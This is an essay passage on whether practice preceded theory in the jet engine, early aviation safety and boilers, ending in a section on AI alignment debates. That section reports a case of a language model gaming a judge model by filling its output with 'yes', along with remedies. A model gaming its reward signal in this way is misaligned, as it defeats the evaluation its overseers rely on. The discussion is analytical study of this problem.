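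Wallace overstates the case in writing that no available theory could explain the drag Whitcomb was investigating, since Busemann's pipes came from the theory of high-speed flow. Wallace acknowledges that the area rule was implicit in Wallace Hayes's doctoral thesis on supersonic flow, published in 1947. Two British researchers had done related mathematical work. In 1944 the German aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann had designed a fighter with a narrowed fuselage, although he was trying to follow the direction of the air over a swept wing rather than smooth out the total cross-section.

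Both NASA and Wallace suggest that Hayes missed the rule because he worked with symbols while Whitcomb thought in pictures. This is hard to test, and it may matter more that Whitcomb had measurements he could not explain and was trying to make a particular kind of aircraft fly faster. NASA's history says that Whitcomb reached the rule independently of Hayes. Like Kutta, Hayes had published the relevant mathematics before an engineer solved the practical problem without it.

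Several of Whitcomb's colleagues were sceptical when he presented the rule at Langley, but Busemann defended it, saying, "Whitcomb comes up with a brilliant idea and calls it a rule of thumb". Jones later gave the rule a firm theoretical basis and extended it to speeds well above the speed of sound.

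## Whether the jet engine depended on theory

Turbojets made swept wings worth having. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor through a shaft. The gas then rushes out of the back, and the reaction pushes the aircraft forward.

The turbojet is a kind of gas turbine. John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but for more than a century nobody got useful power from one.

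### An engine that has to drive its own compressor

A steam engine uses very little of its power to pump water into the boiler, because water takes up so little room. A pound of air takes up about 800 times as much room as a pound of water, so compressing it takes far more work, and in a jet engine the turbine has to supply all of that work.

Suppose a perfect turbine would produce 300 units of work from the hot gas, and a perfect compressor would need 150. If each is only 65 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 300 × 0.65 = 195 units and the compressor needs 150 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 231, so the engine cannot keep itself turning.

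| Efficiency of each part | Turbine produces | Compressor needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 65% | 195 | 231 | −36 |
| 80% | 240 | 187.5 | 52.5 |
| 85% | 255 | 176.5 | 78.5 |

The engine in this example produces no useful output until efficiency reaches about 71 per cent. Above that point, small improvements matter a great deal, and going from 80 to 85 per cent increases the output by half. Below it, an inventor can still test the compressor separately to see whether it is improving.

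Early builders ran into this problem repeatedly. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* describes a gas turbine that Franz Stolze tested in Berlin between 1900 and 1904. The engine needed a compressor efficiency of over 70 per cent to keep running, which its compressor did not reach. At Cornell University, Sanford Moss built an experimental gas turbine whose compressor took more power than the turbine delivered. In Paris, Charles Lemale and René Armengaud built a large machine, rated at 400 horsepower, that kept itself running in 1905 but produced almost no surplus power.

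### Griffith's theory of blades

The compressor was the harder part to improve. In the 1880s Charles Parsons, the British steam turbine pioneer, patented an axial compressor, in which air flows along the shaft through alternate rings of moving and fixed blades. One of his machines had 80 stages and reached 70 per cent efficiency. But his compressors could not compete with other types, and he stopped making them in 1908.

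Meher-Homji blames Parsons's use of turbine blading in a compressor. Gas in a turbine moves towards lower pressure, which helps it follow the blades. Air in a compressor moves towards higher pressure, so it easily separates from the blades, as it does from a stalled wing.

Alan Arnold Griffith, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, argued in his 1926 report *An Aerodynamic Theory of Turbine Design* that existing compressors performed badly because their blades were running stalled. Designers had thought of the blades mainly as the walls of a passage. Griffith treated each blade as an aerofoil, so that designers could use wing theory to choose a curve and an angle that kept the flow attached.

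Howell (1976) reports in *Griffith's early ideas on turbomachinery aerodynamics* that Griffith believed well-designed compressors and turbines could both exceed 90 per cent efficiency, and gave formulas for calculating it. In the example above, 90 per cent would leave 103 units of useful work, almost twice as much as 80 per cent. Georges Darrieus also saw the connection. In a paper that Howell cites, presented in France that May, two months before Griffith's report, Darrieus applied the aerofoil theory of Lanchester and Prandtl to steam turbines.

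Farnborough followed up the idea slowly. Hawthorne (1978), in *Aircraft propulsion from the back room*, cites 1928 wind-tunnel tests on cascades (rows of identical blades held still in an airstream) and a later test of turbine blades with aerofoil sections. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* states that Farnborough dropped the research in 1930 and revived it in 1936 only because a private company had begun work on a jet engine. A small axial test compressor called Anne first ran in 1938. The group, led by the engineer Hayne Constant, was still planning engines to drive propellers, but switched to the turbojet in 1939.

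Griffith's theory was only a start, because each blade in a row disturbs the air around its neighbours. Designers relied on measurements from cascades, and they could not realistically calculate the flow through a row of compressor blades until the late 1980s. The Cambridge chronology describes the early axial compressor as "an aerodynamic nightmare" whose worst problems lasted until the early 1950s. Engineers solved them partly with valves that released some of the air and blades whose angle could change while the engine ran.

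Even so, the axial compressor is the part of the jet engine that most clearly depended on theory. Parsons, an accomplished engineer with a successful turbine business, gave up on axial compressors after making 41 of them. Parameter variation would have been very expensive, because a compressor has many rows of blades and changing one row affects the air reaching the next. The German Junkers Jumo 004, the first turbojet in mass production, had an axial compressor whose blading came from the aerodynamic research institute that Prandtl had founded at Göttingen.

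### Constant's presumptive anomaly

The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the turbojet began with a presumptive anomaly, in which scientists predict that a technology will fail or be surpassed while it still works well. In *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (2018), Budrass traces the prediction to research on high-speed flow, which by 1930 suggested that propellers and ordinary wings would become much less efficient as aircraft approached the speed of sound.

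A propeller reaches that speed before the aircraft does. Suppose a propeller ten feet across turns 20 times a second, so that its tips move round at π × 10 × 20 ≈ 628 feet a second. If the aircraft flies at 300 miles an hour, or 440 feet a second, the tips meet the air at:

√(628² + 440²) ≈ 767 feet a second

At 30,000 feet this is Mach 0.77. At 500 miles an hour the propeller tips would meet the air at about 965 feet a second, or Mach 0.97, and shock waves would waste much of the engine's power. The evidence for this came from experiment as well as theory. In the 1920s British researchers measured the loss by running a model propeller with its tips moving at up to 1.2 times the speed of sound.

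The other part of Constant's argument is that theory showed what might work instead. Thin air at high altitude lets an aircraft fly faster for the same drag, but it starves a piston engine of oxygen. A gas turbine suffers from the thin air too, but it benefits from the cold, because the work needed to compress a pound of air is proportional to the air's absolute temperature. If the air is at −45 °C instead of 15 °C, the ideal compressor in the earlier example needs 150 × 228 ÷ 288 ≈ 119 units. At 80 per cent efficiency, the work left over is then:

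240 − (119 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 91

This compares with 52.5 on the ground. Speed also helps, because at 500 miles an hour, slowing the oncoming air in the intake can raise its pressure by up to about 40 per cent before it reaches the compressor. A gas turbine too poor to run a factory could therefore be a good engine for a fast aircraft, and tests on factory engines would not have shown this.

Constant thought this explained why the pioneers came from outside the aero-engine industry. They understood aerodynamics and had no attachment to pistons. Budrass adds that in 1938 the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt told the German air ministry he would not use a planned 2,350-horsepower piston engine in his fighters even if he could get it. He thought it would waste fuel and materials because of the rising drag and the falling efficiency of propellers. Existing fighters were still improving, so this is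 good evidence that a practical designer took the prediction seriously.

### Whittle and von Ohain

The career of Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force pilot, fits Constant's account well. In 1928, as a cadet, he wrote a thesis arguing that aircraft could exceed 500 miles an hour only at high altitude and would need a new kind of engine. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes how Whittle considered rockets, a turbine driving a propeller, and a fan driven by a piston engine. In late 1929 it "suddenly occurred" to him that a turbine could replace the piston engine. He had combined known devices to solve a problem that aerodynamics had defined.

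The Air Ministry turned Whittle down on Griffith's advice. It objected that no available metal could stand the heat and stress, and that the engine would burn too much fuel. These objections were reasonable for the components of the day. Whittle needed to raise compressor efficiency from about 65 to 80 per cent, while compressing air to four times its original pressure instead of two and a half. But Griffith also had a gas turbine of his own to promote, and although he understood compressor blades better than anyone, he misjudged which engine was worth building. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) reports that he still considered the jet engine uncompetitive in March 1937, a month before Whittle's first one ran.

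Whittle also chose a different kind of compressor from Griffith's. In Whittle's centrifugal compressor, a spinning wheel flings the air outwards and a widening passage, the diffuser, slows it down and raises its pressure. Piston engines already used small compressors of this type as superchargers. Whittle's company, Power Jets, improved its compressor through repeated redesign and testing, and reached 80 per cent efficiency only with the W.2/700 engine, well after the first British jet flight in May 1941. The engine that flew therefore did not apply Griffith's theory.

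Whittle did use theory to design the turbine. Gas leaving the nozzles swirls at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre of the shaft. The blades of his first turbine ran from 5.8 to 8.2 inches from the centre, so the gas should have swirled about 41 per cent faster at their roots than at their tips, while the tips moved 41 per cent faster than the roots. A blade therefore needs considerable twist to meet the gas at the correct angle along its whole length. Whittle was amazed to find that the experienced turbine engineers building his engine had not allowed for this. Tests in 1938 gave his redesigned turbine an efficiency of 84 per cent. But this theory was useful rather than essential, since the Jumo 004 flew with a turbine based on steam practice and without Whittle's blade design.

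Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, began working on a jet engine because he disliked the noise and vibration of a piston-engined airliner and wanted a smoother engine. This counts against Constant's account of what first motivated von Ohain, but not against its explanation of the design. By 1934 von Ohain had calculated that a jet aircraft could fly at 500 miles an hour, and he wanted the intake to slow the air before it reached any part sensitive to the speed of sound. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936, and an aircraft with his engine made the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939.

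Historians usually treat Whittle's and von Ohain's jet engines as independent inventions. Mortimer, in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, doubts this because Whittle's patent was public from 1931 and copies went to German research establishments, probably including Göttingen. But he offers no evidence that von Ohain saw it, and von Ohain's first engine had a different layout, with gas flowing inwards through the turbine. Sources also disagree about whose engine ran first, dating von Ohain's first successful test to either the spring or September of 1937.

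Theory was probably necessary for anyone to pursue the turbojet as early as 1929, when its parts were still so poor. The best reason to doubt this is the turbosupercharger, which Moss developed for General Electric after his failure at Cornell. It used a piston engine's exhaust to drive a turbine, which drove a centrifugal compressor. A burner between the compressor and the turbine would have made it a crude turbojet, and Moss later joked about how close he had come. But a turbosupercharger was useful even if inefficient, because it ran on energy that would otherwise be wasted. Its makers had no comparable reason to try the burner unless they had calculated that fast flight at high altitude would make the combination worthwhile. Better superchargers might still have led engineers to the turbojet later.

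### What the builders learned by testing

Combustion gave Whittle the most trouble. He wanted to burn 3.3 gallons of fuel a minute in a space of six cubic feet, about ten times the intensity of the best boilers. He could use chemistry to calculate how much heat the fuel would release, but not to work out how to keep a flame alight in such fast-moving air or spread the heat evenly. In January 1939 alone, Power Jets tried ten devices for vaporising the fuel and nine changes to the flame tubes. The problem eased in late 1940, when Isaac Lubbock of Shell developed a chamber that sprayed in the fuel as fine droplets. Von Ohain had put off the same problem by running his first engine on hydrogen, which burns easily.

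Some of the dangers had much simpler causes. During its first runs in April 1937, Whittle's engine several times sped up to 8,000 revolutions a minute with the fuel valve closed. His team eventually found that earlier pump tests had left a pool of fuel in the combustion chamber.

Vibration was a mixed case. In the summer of 1943 the turbine blades of the Jumo 004 began to break. Its designer, Anselm Franz, had a musician stroke the blades with a violin bow and listen for the note at which they rang. Max Bentele, an expert on vibration, then traced the failures to the engine's six combustion chambers and the three struts behind the turbine. Each blade received six pushes per revolution, so at 9,000 revolutions a minute it received:

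6 × 9,000 ÷ 60 = 900 pushes a second

This was close to the blades' natural frequency, so the vibration built up until they cracked. Junkers made the blades a millimetre shorter and more tapered, and lowered the top speed to 8,700 revolutions a minute. Bentele needed the theory of resonance to explain the failures, and physicists had understood it for generations, but the engineers looked for resonance only after blades had broken.

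No theory could predict how long a new alloy would last at red heat under such loads. British firms solved much of the problem with Nimonic 80, a nickel-rich alloy. Germany was short of nickel, and Budrass reports that German turbine blades lasted only about 25 hours. The Luftwaffe replaced the engines that often, which was tolerable partly because a fighter on the Western Front survived an average of 25 hours in service.

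### Companies, factories and failed prototypes

Constant's account, like most popular ones, concentrates on a few inventors. Giffard (2022), in *The development and production of turbojet aero-engines*, objects that this focus leaves out most of the work. She argues that the jet engine came out of the existing aero-engine industry, and that invention, development and production cannot be separated. German firms built nearly 6,500 turbojets during the war, many of them with slave labour, while British firms built about 745. Neither Whittle nor von Ohain controlled the mass production of engines.

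This objection counts strongly against the idea that Whittle or von Ohain created the jet engine alone, but less against the claim that the engine depended on theory. In a passage Mortimer quotes, Giffard concludes that the most influential work came from the Farnborough group inspired by Griffith. If she is right, Whittle and von Ohain mattered less than people think and aerodynamic theory mattered more. Mortimer replies that Farnborough had abandoned the subject until Whittle's company revived its interest. The Cambridge chronology supports him, although it was written by Whittle's son Ian. Budrass thinks Giffard's own evidence favours Constant, because it shows that established British firms and officials repeatedly failed to see how different the new engine was.

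Philip Scranton's histories begin where Constant's largely ends, with the engineers who had to make the engines reliable. *Turbulence and Redesign* (Scranton 2007) describes American jet development in the 1940s and 1950s as repeated redesign in response to problems in testing and service. According to Rutgers-Camden, his university, the United States went through scores of failed prototypes and spent $2.5 billion on the engine used in the B-52 bomber. France employed German engineers after the war and still needed about eight years of trial and error to get a reliable engine.

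The university adds that the B-52's engine cost more than the atomic bomb. The university probably did not adjust for inflation, since the bomb had cost about $2 billion by 1945 and American prices rose by almost half over the next eight years. But the expense was still enormous, and it came after engineers everywhere knew that turbojets worked and had Griffith's approach to blade design.

Even with a finished design, a firm could fail to build a jet engine well. Scranton (2011), in *Mastering failure*, describes how the American firm Curtiss-Wright obtained a licence to build the Sapphire, a tough and reliable British jet engine. It badly botched the job, although it had made piston engines for decades.

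## What learning by trial and error cost in lives

The first people to test gliders and aeroplanes had to ride in them. Otto Lilienthal died in August 1896, after his glider stalled and fell about 50 feet. Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Percy Pilcher, a British engineer who had learned from Lilienthal, died in October 1899 after part of his glider's tail broke in flight.

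Thomas Selfridge, a US Army lieutenant, was the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. He was Orville Wright's passenger at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 17 September 1908, when a propeller broke and the machine hit the ground nose first. According to the University of Houston, the Wrights traced the break to stress fractures and redesigned the aeroplane, and the army made its pilots wear helmets.

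### Counting the dead

Three years later, the New York Times' *Aeroplane Victims Now Number 100* (1911) listed one death in 1908, four in 1909, 32 in 1910 and 63 in 1911 up to 14 October.

The newspaper's list of a hundred deaths wrongly includes some people and omits others. It counts the French war minister, who was standing on the ground when an aeroplane hit him. Dave Lam, who compiled Early Aviators' *Aircraft Deaths*, notes that "Walter Archer", supposedly killed in Colorado in 1910, never existed. Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* finds little evidence for Enea Rossi, one of the four deaths in 1909. Lam also lists people the newspaper missed, such as John Broder, who died in Georgia on 5 October 1911.

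Later totals differ much more. *Death Levies Heavy Toll*, in Utah Digital Newspapers, reports that record-keepers in Washington had counted 462 dead by April 1914, while Lam lists more than 1,000 names up to that August. Lam includes bystanders, deaths in the Balkan wars and a few reports he doubts, but the earlier counts probably also missed many people.

### Deaths per mile

Deaths rose partly because far more people were flying. Roger de Pagniat estimated how much they flew, and the Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914) published his estimates. The last column is calculated from the others.

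| Year | Airmen | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 50 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,000 |
| 1910 | 500 | 600,000 | 20 or 29 | 30,000 or 21,000 |
| 1911 | 4,500 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 30,000 |
| 1912 | 5,800 or 3,800 | 12,500,000 | 140 | 89,000 |

The second figures for 1910 and 1912 come from the Taranaki Daily News' *Aerial Navigation* (1914), which printed the same telegram with different numbers. For 1910, 29 deaths is more likely than 20, since the New York Times counted 32.

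On these estimates, flying became about three times safer per mile between 1911 and 1912. But the risk to each airman rose from one in 58 to at least one in 41, because the average airman flew at least four times as far.

The mileages are little better than guesses. For 1911, Papers Past's *Safety in the Air* gives only 4,900 miles per death. The French Aero Club claimed one death per 100,000 kilometres (62,000 miles), but it was trying to show that people exaggerated the danger. All these sources agree that flying was getting safer per mile.

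The club's figures also give a death rate per hour. Wairarapa Age's *Aeroplaning* (1912) reports that French airmen covered 2.6 million kilometres in 1911 and spent 30,000 hours in the air. One death per 100,000 kilometres means 26 deaths, or one every 1,150 hours. The Society of Actuaries' *Aviation Statistics* puts the death rate of captains on US domestic airlines from 1952 to 1964 at 0.0013 per 1,000 hours, or one death every 770,000 hours. Per hour, flying in France in 1911 was almost 700 times as deadly as it was for those captains. Airlines have since become much safer, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no American airline lost a pilot in the crash of a passenger airliner, in well over 100 million hours of flying.

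### What caused the accidents

| Cause | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Structural failure | Léon Delagrange, January 1910 | The left wing of his Blériot monoplane broke in a turn, and then the right wing collapsed |
| Stall | Pilot and passenger of a Flanders monoplane, May 1912 | The aeroplane side-slipped, stalled and fell 200 feet |
| Engine failure | Clément van Maasdijk, August 1910 | The engine stopped and the biplane turned over |
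| Lack of training | Charles Clarke, September 1911 | He had no licence, and borrowed a monoplane more powerful than the one he had learned on |
| Exhibition flying | J. J. Frisbie, September 1911 | A jeering crowd drove him to fly a damaged biplane |

Many accidents had more than one cause. Antonio Fernández died in 1909 when his engine exploded at 1,000 feet, but he had also ignored his mechanic and tied up a defective part with twine.

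Builders could have prevented some of the structural failures with the knowledge they had. Lift grows with the square of speed, as designers knew before anyone flew. Suppose an aeroplane can just stay up at 40 miles an hour, with its wings at the angle that gives the most lift. If the pilot pulls up suddenly to the same angle at 70 miles an hour, the wings have to carry:

(70 ÷ 40)² ≈ 3 times the aeroplane's weight

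A wing strong enough for level flight may break when the pilot pulls out of a dive. A builder can test for this weakness on the ground by turning a wing upside down and loading it with sand until it breaks. The writer John Ledeboer therefore overstated the case in 1912 when he argued, in an article reprinted in Papers Past's *Dangers of Aviation*, that builders could learn about such weaknesses only by flying.

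Builders were sometimes slow to learn from crashes. Hubert Le Blon died in April 1910, when the wings of his Blériot failed in the same way as Delagrange's. According to Smithsonian magazine, Blériot's company took another two years to change the design.

Official inquiries helped. Britain's Royal Aero Club set up a committee in 1912 to investigate serious accidents. That September, after several fatal crashes, the War Office stopped army pilots from flying monoplanes. According to *Progress on Standardised Lines*, a government committee cleared the monoplane as a type the following March. It also recommended alterations, and a member of parliament was still asking about them in July (Hansard (1913)).

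### How pilots learned to recover from a spin

In a spin, a stalled aeroplane drops steeply while turning. Hoff (2014) writes in *The Aeroplane Spin Motion* that people at first took this for a kind of side-slip and thought the pilot should push the rudder towards the turn. That makes a spin worse, so pilots who trusted this theory were in more danger than they would have been with no theory at all.

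On 25 August 1912 Lieutenant Wilfred Parke was gliding down in a spiral from above 600 feet over Salisbury Plain when his Avro biplane began to spin. Airscape's *In a spin* (2015) reprints the account that Flight magazine published six days later. Parke opened the throttle, pulled the stick back to raise the nose, and pushed the rudder into the turn, but none of this worked. He felt the spin throwing him outwards, so about 50 feet from the ground he pushed the rudder hard the other way as a last resort. The aeroplane straightened out at once, and he landed safely.

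Parke's remedy spread slowly, although Flight had described it in detail. Evan Hadingham writes in HistoryNet that Harry Hawker made the same mistakes in a spin in 1914 and survived only because he came down in trees. Hawker soon deliberately entered another spin and recovered. In 1916 Frank Courtney, a test pilot at Farnborough, remembered Parke's account during an accidental spin and got out of it. His colleague Frank Goodden then tested spins systematically and found that the pilot should also push the stick forward. British instructors were teaching spins by 1917.

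The physicist Frederick Lindemann began measuring spins in flight that summer. He memorised his instrument readings during each spin and wrote them down after he recovered. In March 1918 he published an explanation of spins with two colleagues, one of whom, Hermann Glauert, later promoted the circulation theory.

The explanation depends on what happens when one wing drops. Suppose an aeroplane is flying at 60 feet a second and one wingtip is falling at 6 feet a second. The falling tip meets the air at an angle about 6 degrees greater than the middle of the wing does, and the rising tip at an angle about 6 degrees smaller. If the wing stalls at 15 degrees, the result depends on how it was flying:

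| Angle in the middle | Falling tip | Rising tip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 14° | 2° | The falling side lifts more, and the roll stops |
| 16° | 22° | 10° | The falling side is stalled and lifts less, so the roll continues |

Pushing the stick forward brings the wing back below the stalling angle, and opposite rudder slows the turning.

Pilots therefore had a working remedy more than five years before anyone published an explanation. The theory is still not good enough to replace testing. Hoff finds that no published method reliably predicts whether a new aeroplane will recover from a spin, and mentions that Cessna lost a light-aeroplane prototype in spin tests. In the 1920s Melvill Jones and a colleague calculated the motion of one aeroplane during the few seconds in which it goes from steady flight into a spin. Martin (1988), in *The Spinning of Aircraft*, quotes their remark that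 the work took a skilled calculator many months.

It is hard to say how many people died because pilots did not know how to recover from a spin. Martin reports only two spin accidents between Parke's escape and the First World War, while Hadingham writes of countless victims of stalls and spins over the next few years. Witnesses who had never heard of a spin may well have described one as a dive or a side-slip.

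### How the Wrights limited their risk

The Wright brothers started with a kite in 1899. They flew their 1900 glider mostly without a pilot, on ropes, and later used a wind tunnel to settle some questions that would otherwise have required flights. When they did glide, they stayed low over soft sand. In September 1902 Wilbur pulled the elevator the wrong way, stalled one wing and hit the sand. Orville had a similar crash three days later. A stall had killed Lilienthal, but neither brother was hurt.

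The Wrights' safety record with powered machines is weaker evidence that their caution worked. By the end of 1905 they had made about 160 powered flights, covering about 160 miles, according to Early Aviators' *The Very Earliest Early Birds*. At de Pagniat's rate for 1908, one death every 1,000 miles, ordinary fliers would have had about an 85 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. That rate is based on a single death, Selfridge's, which occurred in the Wrights' own machine.

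Staying low also became worse advice once pilots knew how to stop a spin, because recovery takes height. In December 1912 Parke turned back at low altitude with a failing engine, stalled and was killed, although he knew how to recover from a spin.

### Boiler explosions

Steam engines killed people mainly when their boilers burst. Newcomen's low-pressure boilers were fairly safe, but high-pressure steam was much more dangerous. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four people. Trevithick responded by fitting a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low.

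Boiler explosions on American steamboats, which used high-pressure engines, killed hundreds of people in the 1820s and 1830s. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, appointed a committee to find out why boilers exploded, and the US Treasury paid for its experiments. The committee's tests showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler violently. They did not support the theory, which some people held, that red-hot iron turned steam into hydrogen, which then exploded. The committee also measured the strength of boiler iron and copper at different temperatures.

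Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. The second allowed at most 110 pounds per square inch in a new boiler 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick. The stress tending to split such a boiler along its length is the pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the thickness:

110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch

Good iron broke at about 60,000 pounds per square inch, so the law left a factor of safety of about 6.5, and somewhat less at the riveted joints. Calculating this requires mechanics and a testing machine, but not thermodynamics.

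The 1852 law covered only steamboats carrying passengers. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for boilers on land, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. Engineers had understood the main danger for some eighty years by then, but most factories had lacked a rule that someone would enforce.

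### How many deaths theory could have prevented

The circulation theory of lift would probably have saved few of the early airmen. It could not predict a stall, so it would not have helped Lilienthal. Builders could not have used it to work out how strong a wing spar had to be, and it would not have changed Frisbie's decision to fly.

By 1928 designers had Prandtl's wing theory and pilots had an explanation of the spin, but accidents continued. Papers Past's *Growing Safer* attributes at least half of that year's American accidents to careless or incompetent flying, and only about 20 per cent to structural or engine failure.

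Getka (2024), in *Quite Young Limbs that Bled*, makes a similar case about the First World War. About 164 American pilots died in combat, and several times as many died in accidents. Getka blames the army for rushing cadets through training and giving them badly built aeroplanes, whereas historians often blame the newness of the technology. Getka's argument is persuasive for 1917 and 1918, when the British were already teaching spin recovery, but less so for 1910, when no instructor could have taught it.

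Early aviation is therefore poor evidence that working without a theory must kill many people. Better training, ground tests and earlier knowledge of how to recover from a spin would probably have saved more people than a theory of the wing. But pilots learned how to recover only because Parke survived to describe what he had done, and because each accident killed few enough people that others could keep flying and learn from it.

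## What AI researchers infer for alignment

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, described current machine learning as alchemy in an award acceptance speech at NIPS, a large conference on the subject. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Rahimi complained that researchers relied on methods nobody understood, especially in deep learning, which uses neural networks, large webs of simple connected units.

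### The argument about alchemy

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had helped develop neural networks, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before there was a theory of them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice, which is close to Rosenberg's account of how devices lead to science.

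Only some of the examples show practice preceding theory. Steam engines came before thermodynamics. But LeCun paired radio with information theory, which deals with how much information a signal can carry, and left out Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, which came before radio. Alan Turing likewise described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

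LeCun's better argument was about the harm of insisting on theory. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. For some simpler methods, mathematicians can prove that the steps lead to the best possible numbers. They had no such proof for neural networks, which worked anyway. According to LeCun, researchers therefore neglected neural networks for more than ten years and worked on methods with proofs, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light when they dropped them elsewhere.

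In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work, but said the real problem was teaching. He said newcomers saw whole models that worked, but no small building blocks that explained them, so he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. He was asking for engineering science, and work like Smeaton's measurements of water wheels would have met much of that request.

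The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert raised a more basic objection in 2023, telling VentureBeat that earlier engineers understood the mechanisms they used because they built on natural science. Engineers can design a dam of any size because theory covers how water behaves, he said, but language models are too big for anyone to know how to investigate them. His account of the history is half right. Newcomen could draw on research into air pressure, but engineers improved his engine for over a century without a correct theory of heat.

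VentureBeat also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who said that the company had not built ChatGPT itself but "a process which builds the thing". This is a larger difference from steam. Newcomen chose every valve in his engine and knew what it was for, whereas AI developers choose the data and the training method and then have to investigate the network that training produces.

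*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how to build machines as intelligent as animals and people. LeCun calls this a scientific question and expects it to need several conceptual breakthroughs, not just more computing. This is consistent with his earlier view if the breakthroughs are ideas for new designs, which may work before anyone can explain them.

Neither man was discussing alignment in 2017. LeCun claimed that people can build something useful before they understand it, and language models have proved him right. His claim does not address how to know in advance that a new system will be safe.

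### Testing and fixing, as with steam

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP in between, in order of increasing difficulty.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, applying the scale to alignment. He says that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is trivial or about as hard as the steam engine. Developers could still fail in that case, but he does not expect them to. The claim leaves open whether all the bad behaviour is easy to detect.

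Readers of that essay disagree about what the steam engine stands for. One commenter takes it as an amount of work, measurable in hours. Another takes it to mean that methods much like today's would keep working all the way to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A third thinks it means developers would not have to succeed on the first try. The third reading fits the history best, because the steam engine took many hours of work but its builders could keep trying.

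A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) describes a failure of the kind that testing catches. The commenter was training a language model with a second model as judge. The judge answered a yes-or-no question about each text the first model wrote, and training rewarded the first model when the judge was more likely to answer yes than no. But a "yes" in the text made the judge more likely to answer yes, so the first model became agreeable, then began every sentence with "yes", and eventually wrote nothing else.

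The usual remedy is to stop training before the model gets that far. The commenter considers this the worst of four remedies, because the model has already started to learn the wrong lesson, and would rather change how the judge scores the text. Another remedy, averaging the faulty model with the original one, works well in practice. Although the commenter is optimistic about testing and fixing, they would not rely on this remedy for a superintelligent model, because it means creating a misaligned system first and repairing it afterwards.

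### Understanding before building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, disputes the usual history, in which steam engines came before the theory behind them. In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo remarked to him that the deep principles governing engines were not crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until people could measure heat and its flow, and "until the math was there". Ngo apparently accepted the correction, and they moved on.

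Ngo should not have accepted Yudkowsky's claim, because Newcomen's engines pumped out mines for half a century before Black discovered latent heat. The claim is closer to the truth about Watt, who measured the heat in steam, but Watt denied that Black's theory had led him to the separate condenser.

Yudkowsky and Ngo were discussing whether an AI could invent something like nanotechnology by shallow pattern-matching, which is only indirectly a question about how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought this would require new abstract concepts, and that an AI able to produce them would also be able to notice people and itself. If he was right, researchers cannot count on a weak and harmless AI to do the hardest thinking for them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find ever cleverer uses for narrow systems. He also pointed out that tinkering could improve ploughs but would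 never have produced relativity.

Soares complains that AI developers have stopped trying to work out how minds work and simply train enormous networks. He would be more hopeful if researchers could hand-write small programs that do part of what trained networks do, and predict a network's odd failures. This is close to the standard Carnot set for a theory of engines.

But Soares does not think that such a science would be enough. He gives three reasons:

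- Understanding how a network works would show people how to make it more powerful, probably before it showed them how to make it safe.
- Until the science is mature, officials cannot tell a real solution from a false one. One company will point to its model's politeness, another to tests of deception, and a third to AIs that watch each other.
- Even a good theory may fail the first time people rely on it in new conditions.

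For the last point, he uses Newton's mechanics, which worked very well until physicists considered speeds close to that of light. Tests at ordinary speeds would give little warning of the error. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion for a satellite moving at 7.8 kilometres a second, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives.

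Soares recommends that humanity stop building more powerful AI and look for another route to a good future. Engineers' first attempts to apply theory in untried conditions have had mixed results. Busemann correctly predicted how swept wings would behave at speeds no aircraft had reached, but Diesel's first design, based on Carnot's cycle, would not have run.

One commenter compared Soares's complaint to saying that aerodynamics was a science until people started building planes. On this view, researchers can study AI better now that they have working systems. Another commenter replied that people understood flight far better than anyone understands language models, and that machine learning is more like ancient cooking or medicine, a collection of recipes that work for unknown reasons. That reply overstates what the flight pioneers understood, since they also lacked an explanation of lift,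 although they could at least see every part of their machines.

### Kites and wind tunnels for AI

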